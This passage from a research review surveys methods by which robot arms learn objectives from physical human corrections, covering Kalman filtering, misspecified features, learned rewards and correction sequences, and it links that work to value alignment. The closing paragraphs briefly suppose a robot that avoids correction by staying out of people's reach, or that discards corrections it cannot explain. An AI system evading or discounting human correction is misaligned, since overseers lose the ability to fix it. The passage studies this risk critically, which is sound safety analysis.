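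This restores some of the active information gathering that the 2017 method gave up for speed. But the robot chooses a situation before it moves and doesn't experiment while carrying the cup. It also considers only the next correction when it chooses.

### Being cautious once corrections stop

The robot can also use its uncertainty when nobody is there to correct it. Losey and O'Malley have it consider its best estimate of the weights along with other sets of weights one standard deviation away. A cautious robot scores each trajectory by the lowest reward it would get under any of these sets, then chooses the trajectory with the highest score. They adapted this from inverse reward design, a method for planning when the objective a designer wrote may be incomplete.

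For a real arm, this means solving one difficult optimisation inside another. Losey and O'Malley therefore reverse the order. The robot finds the best trajectory for each set of weights, picks the set whose best trajectory scores lowest, and plans as though those weights were correct.

The shortcut can work well with one uncertain feature. Suppose the robot estimates the weight on crossing the table at 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it considers weights of −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. Crossing the table has a feature total of 1, and avoiding it has 0. The best possible rewards under the three weights are 0, 0.2 and 0.7 respectively. The robot plans with −0.3 because its best possible reward is the lowest, and so it avoids the table. The full worst-case method gives the same answer.

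But reversing the order can also give the wrong answer. As an illustration (this example isn't from the paper), take two features with estimated weights of (0.5, 0.5), each uncertain by 0.5. The robot considers five sets of weights: (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0). It can choose between three trajectories:

| Feature totals | Lowest reward under the five sets |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 |
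| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 |

The full worst-case method picks the third trajectory, which guarantees a reward of at least 0.2. With the shortcut, the best available reward is 0.5 under (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and 1 under the other two sets. Whichever of the three sets tied for lowest the robot uses, it picks one of the first two trajectories, either of which could earn no reward.

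This happens because the shortcut always ends by planning for a single set of weights. The third trajectory is a compromise that does reasonably well under all five sets but isn't the best under any of them, so the shortcut can't choose it. Losey and O'Malley show example paths in which their cautious robot keeps away from features it is unsure about, but they don't compare the shortcut with the full method.

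### Testing the filter on simulated people

Losey and O'Malley tested the learning method in simulation. A robot arm carried coffee through 48 possible environments, which varied in the starting position and the places of the laptop and table. After each attempt, a simulated person found the point where the robot's path was most wrong and moved only that point towards where it should have been. These corrections were biased, which violated the filter's assumption of purely random error.

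One robot used the basic rule, and another used the Kalman filter. Both saw randomly chosen environments, and the researchers ran each robot 100 times. A third robot used the filter and chose its own environments. The researchers ran it only once, because its choices involved no randomness.

To make the comparison fair, Losey and O'Malley set the basic rule's learning rate at each step to the average gain of the Kalman robot. The basic rule could therefore also learn more slowly over time, but it had to use the same rate for every weight.

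In the first test, the robot began equally uncertain about both weights, and both Kalman robots learned faster and with less regret than the one using the basic rule. In the second, one weight started nearly right, at 0.9 instead of 1, and the other started at 0 when it should have been −1. Choosing environments was especially helpful in this test.

The second test suited the filter, because Losey and O'Malley gave the nearly correct weight a variance of 0.01 and the wrong one a variance of 1. The Kalman robots therefore started with accurate information about which weight needed correcting. The researchers did not test a robot that started with a low variance for the wrong weight, or compare the filter with the one-at-a-time rule.

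Both approaches also need the robot to start with the right features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that a robot that tracks its uncertainty still only estimates which of its possible objectives is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

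## Later work on corrections and its bearing on value alignment

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup too close to someone's body, and the person pushes the arm away, which also lowers it a little. If the robot's features include height above the table but not distance from people, then under the basic update rule it will learn that the person wants the cup nearer the table. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues started from this example and had the robot check whether any of its features could explain a push before learning from it.

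### Pushes that no known feature explains

The check measures wasted effort. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would push straight down. If they push mostly sideways, they are using more force than they need to lower it, so they probably want something else. The robot works out u\*, the smallest push that would change its known features as much as the real push u did, and computes

β = k / 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

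where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Take a push in two dimensions, with 3 newtons downwards and 4 sideways. Its squared size is 25, and a straight push down would have needed only 9, so β is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. With half a newton sideways instead of 4, β would be 4.

To find out which values of β to expect, the researchers had 12 people push a JACO2 arm to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. They then recalculated β as though the robot knew about only some of these features. Pushes about a known feature had significantly higher values (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The robot uses these measurements to estimate p, the probability that a known feature explains the push, and the update becomes

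new θ = old θ + αp(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

In practice p also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve for both together. When p is 0.1, a push that would add 0.2 to the table weight under the basic rule adds only 0.02.

Twelve people then compared the two rules. In some tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in others it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot knew about the relevant feature in half the tasks. The new rule significantly reduced regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), with no sign of a difference when the robot knew the feature (p = 0.9991). Participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. That makes sense, since ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted. The researchers had calibrated the check separately for each feature,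 on the same type of arm, so the study doesn't show how well the check would work without new calibration data.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Some people who were keeping the cup away from their body also happened to keep it away from a laptop. The robot could represent distance from the laptop but not from the body, so it became falsely confident that they cared about the laptop. It made the opposite mistake with height, failing to recognize a preference it could represent. Its height feature added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best trajectory dropped to the table immediately. People lowered the cup gradually, which made their demonstrations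 look like poor attempts to keep it low. Combining all 12 demonstrations let the robot identify the height feature and reduced, but did not eliminate, its false confidence about the laptop.

### Learning a reward without a list of features

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. In feature expansive reward learning (FERL), a later method from Bobu, Dragan and others, a person teaches the feature separately. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the person moves the robot's arm from where the feature is strong, such as above a laptop, to where it is weak, and a neural network learns the feature from several such movements.

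Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, went further and had a group of neural networks learn the whole reward function. The robot generates slightly altered versions of each trajectory a person provides through a demonstration or correction, then trains the networks to score the person's version higher. People can also rank trajectories, and the robot can choose to show them the ones whose rankings would most reduce its uncertainty.

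The researchers compared this method with the basic rule and with FERL, using a real arm and simulated people who gave 20 demonstrations and corrections. The table shows how the new method's regret compared at the end:

| What the robot knew | Carry close to table | Avoid laptop | Keep cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant features | Similar to both | Similar to basic rule, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
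| Only distance to the goal | Similar to basic rule, better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| No features | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

Features therefore help when the designer has chosen the right ones but do harm when an important one is missing, and more feedback doesn't necessarily fix this. In another simulation, Mehta and Losey tested an earlier method that learned from rankings but lacked one of three relevant features. It performed worse as people gave more rankings, because it kept treating them as information about the two features it had.

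Fifteen people also taught a robot arm with the new method and three other methods that learn without predefined features. The new method had lower regret than all three when the task was to keep away from the person, and lower regret than two of them in the other tasks. But only five people did each task, and none of them tried the basic correction rule. Mehta and Losey say they can't guarantee safe behaviour unless designers add limits, such as a maximum speed.

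### Corrections that make sense only together

The basic rule treats each push as independent. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, used two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to show why this can fail. A person can push only one arm at a time. To move the bag left, they have to push one arm first, which squeezes or stretches the bag, then push the other to restore its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation infers that the person doesn't care about the bag's shape.

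Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of K corrections instead:

D = Σ dᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ; θ) − γ Σ ‖uₜ‖²

Here ξₜ is the trajectory after correction t, and uₜ is the push. The number d gives earlier trajectories less importance, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The robot then compares D with D\*, the best score that any sequence of K corrections could have achieved under the same weights. The probability of the sequence is proportional to exp(D − D\*).

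For example, suppose the person's sequence scores 3 out of a possible 3.5 under one set of weights, and 4 out of a possible 6 under another. The likelihoods are exp(−0.5) and exp(−2), so the sequence is about 4.5 times as likely under the first set. A person who wanted the second objective could have scored much higher on it.

Nine people corrected the two robot arms in person. The new method, which used the sequence of corrections, identified the right objective 82% of the time, compared with 31% for a method that treated corrections as independent and 53% for one that used only the final trajectory. There were three possible objectives, so the independent method did about as well as guessing. Individual pushes are especially misleading in this task. In a simpler simulation with a single robot, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the sequence.

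Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, questioned whether a robot should learn from the size of a push. As the robot's motion gets closer to what the person wants, the range of helpful pushes shrinks and overcorrecting becomes easier. Their method uses only the direction of each push and rules out the weights under which a push in that direction would make the motion worse. They proved that the estimate converges on the true weights if corrections point the right way on average, but the proof assumes the robot has the right features. In two games and a drone experiment, people succeeded more often and with fewer corrections than with existing methods.

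### Moving the scene, and correcting large policies

In *Environment Edits* (October 2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato let people correct the robot's surroundings. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until that motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's path hasn't changed, the motion must have become acceptable because of what the person moved.

The researchers tested this with a cup beside a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models could determine which object to avoid when the arm was moved away from both. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area, but the others marked too wide an area or failed to link the feature to the laptop. The researchers made all of these edits themselves and have not yet tested whether other people find it natural to correct a scene.

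Other recent work concerns vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. These models have no short list of weights for a push to change. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, point out that these models also rarely use force as an input. Their system classifies a brief push as a request to guide, yield, slow down, stop or switch targets. It scored 0.904 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy that counts each category equally. Recognising a request to slow down is also a step towards correcting timing, which the 2017 method couldn't do.

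In *BEE* (2026), a separate model predicts how a person would correct the large policy's proposed action and how consistent that correction would be in each dimension. The more consistent people are in a dimension, the more closely the robot follows the human correction. This resembles the Kalman filter's use of different learning rates for different weights, but *BEE* adjusts actions without estimating a list of preferences. *OopsieRecover* (2026), another study of correcting large policies, cites O'Malley's 2017 and 2018 papers with Bajcsy, Losey and Dragan.

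People can also correct such robots by speaking. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) gives the example of a robot that drops an object from too high because it misjudged the depth. A person sees the problem immediately, but a model checking the camera images may miss it.

### Documented links to value alignment

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe value alignment as making a system's values match those of the people around it, so that its actions produce what those people value. They model this as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. In a footnote to their 2021 article, Losey and colleagues say this game is the most general way to formulate physical human-robot interaction.

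The game differs from the problem they approximately solve because the person also has a strategy. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the person has a reason to act informatively, since doing so makes the robot more helpful. To make the point obvious, someone might push the mug lower than they want it. A robot that expected teaching would interpret this correctly, but one using the basic rule would take the exaggeration literally.

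*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that people in an experiment did better with a robot using the cooperative game than with one using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Many participants said they behaved similarly with both, so the benefit may have come mainly from how the robot interpreted their actions. Losey and colleagues didn't test this kind of robot with physical corrections.

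The Kalman-filter paper connects to value alignment differently, because Losey and O'Malley adapted its cautious planning from inverse reward design. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the objective a designer writes down only as evidence of what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the main assumption, that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behaviour in the training environment.

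Suppose a designer tests a coffee robot only in kitchens without laptops and gives laptops a weight of zero. Any other weight would have worked just as well in those tests, so in an office the robot should treat the value of passing over laptops as unknown and go around them.

The institutional links are weaker evidence about what the researchers believed. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which works on value alignment, announced the 2017 paper in a notice titled *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction”* (2017). The notice identifies Dragan as one of the center's principal investigators and reprints the abstract, which doesn't mention alignment. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, helped pay for the 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, helped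 fund the work by Li and colleagues. O'Malley did not co-author either of these two works.

Losey and colleagues write about aligning a robot's behaviour with human preferences about how to do a task, such as how high to carry a cup. They suggest that robots could "conceivably" learn from other kinds of human action too, but they make no claim about advanced AI.

### Does the argument for learning from corrections hold?

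Anyone who wants to apply this research to alignment more broadly needs an argument that the papers don't state in full. It has four premises:

1. People intervene because the robot's objective is wrong.
2. The force they apply shows how it is wrong.
3. The robot can express the right objective with its features.
4. The robot stays open to further correction.

If all four are true, corrections should gradually bring the robot's objective closer to the person's.

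People sometimes bump into robots by accident, and Losey and colleagues say only that contact is "often" intentional. The check by Bobu and colleagues would filter out many accidents, because a random bump is usually an inefficient way to change any known feature. But an accidental push straight down would look exactly like a request to lower the cup. Wang and Fitzgerald also note that people's decisions to intervene don't always match whether the robot is failing.

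Even a deliberate and necessary correction may not mean that the robot's objective is wrong. The robot that misjudged the depth may have had the right objective but faulty sensor data. If it changed its weight on height in response to a correction, it could behave worse once someone fixed the sensor. None of the methods that update weights tests whether a correction concerns the objective.

Imprecise pushes are a smaller problem, and later work offers several good ways to handle them. A robot can learn about one feature at a time, make the largest changes to the weights it is least certain about, use only the direction of a push, or interpret a sequence of pushes together. These methods work best when errors vary from push to push, and are less useful against a consistent bias. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops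 short. They suggest that having the person rank trajectories could help, since the person can still recognise one that goes all the way, but they haven't tested this.

Missing features are the most serious problem for the argument, because the robot can become more confident in the wrong objective as people correct it. Learned rewards reduce this problem but also make it harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a more flexible set of possible objectives will more easily find one that fits any particular correction, even if that objective is wrong. The robot may then need many varied corrections to reveal that no objective fits them all. Small user studies can't show how often this would happen in a home.

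Protecting a robot from bad corrections can make it less open to correction. The basic rule responds to every correction, including accidental ones. The Kalman filter is less affected by accidents, but it is slow to change when it has high confidence in a wrong estimate. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could discard corrections it can't explain and continue with its task. That keeps it from learning the wrong lesson, but it could also mean ignoring a person who is objecting to something the designer forgot. They also suggest that robots working jointly with people could stop and ask, which seems safer when a mistake would have serious consequences.

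The full version of the 2017 model also has a potential problem, which Losey and colleagues don't discuss. A robot that planned around future pushes could avoid the penalty on human effort by staying out of reach. The approximate method doesn't create this incentive because it ignores future pushes when planning, and impedance control lets people move the arm regardless of what the robot has learned. People could therefore correct the robots in these experiments because engineers built them that way. The experiments don't test whether a system that could anticipate and avoid correction would still accept it.
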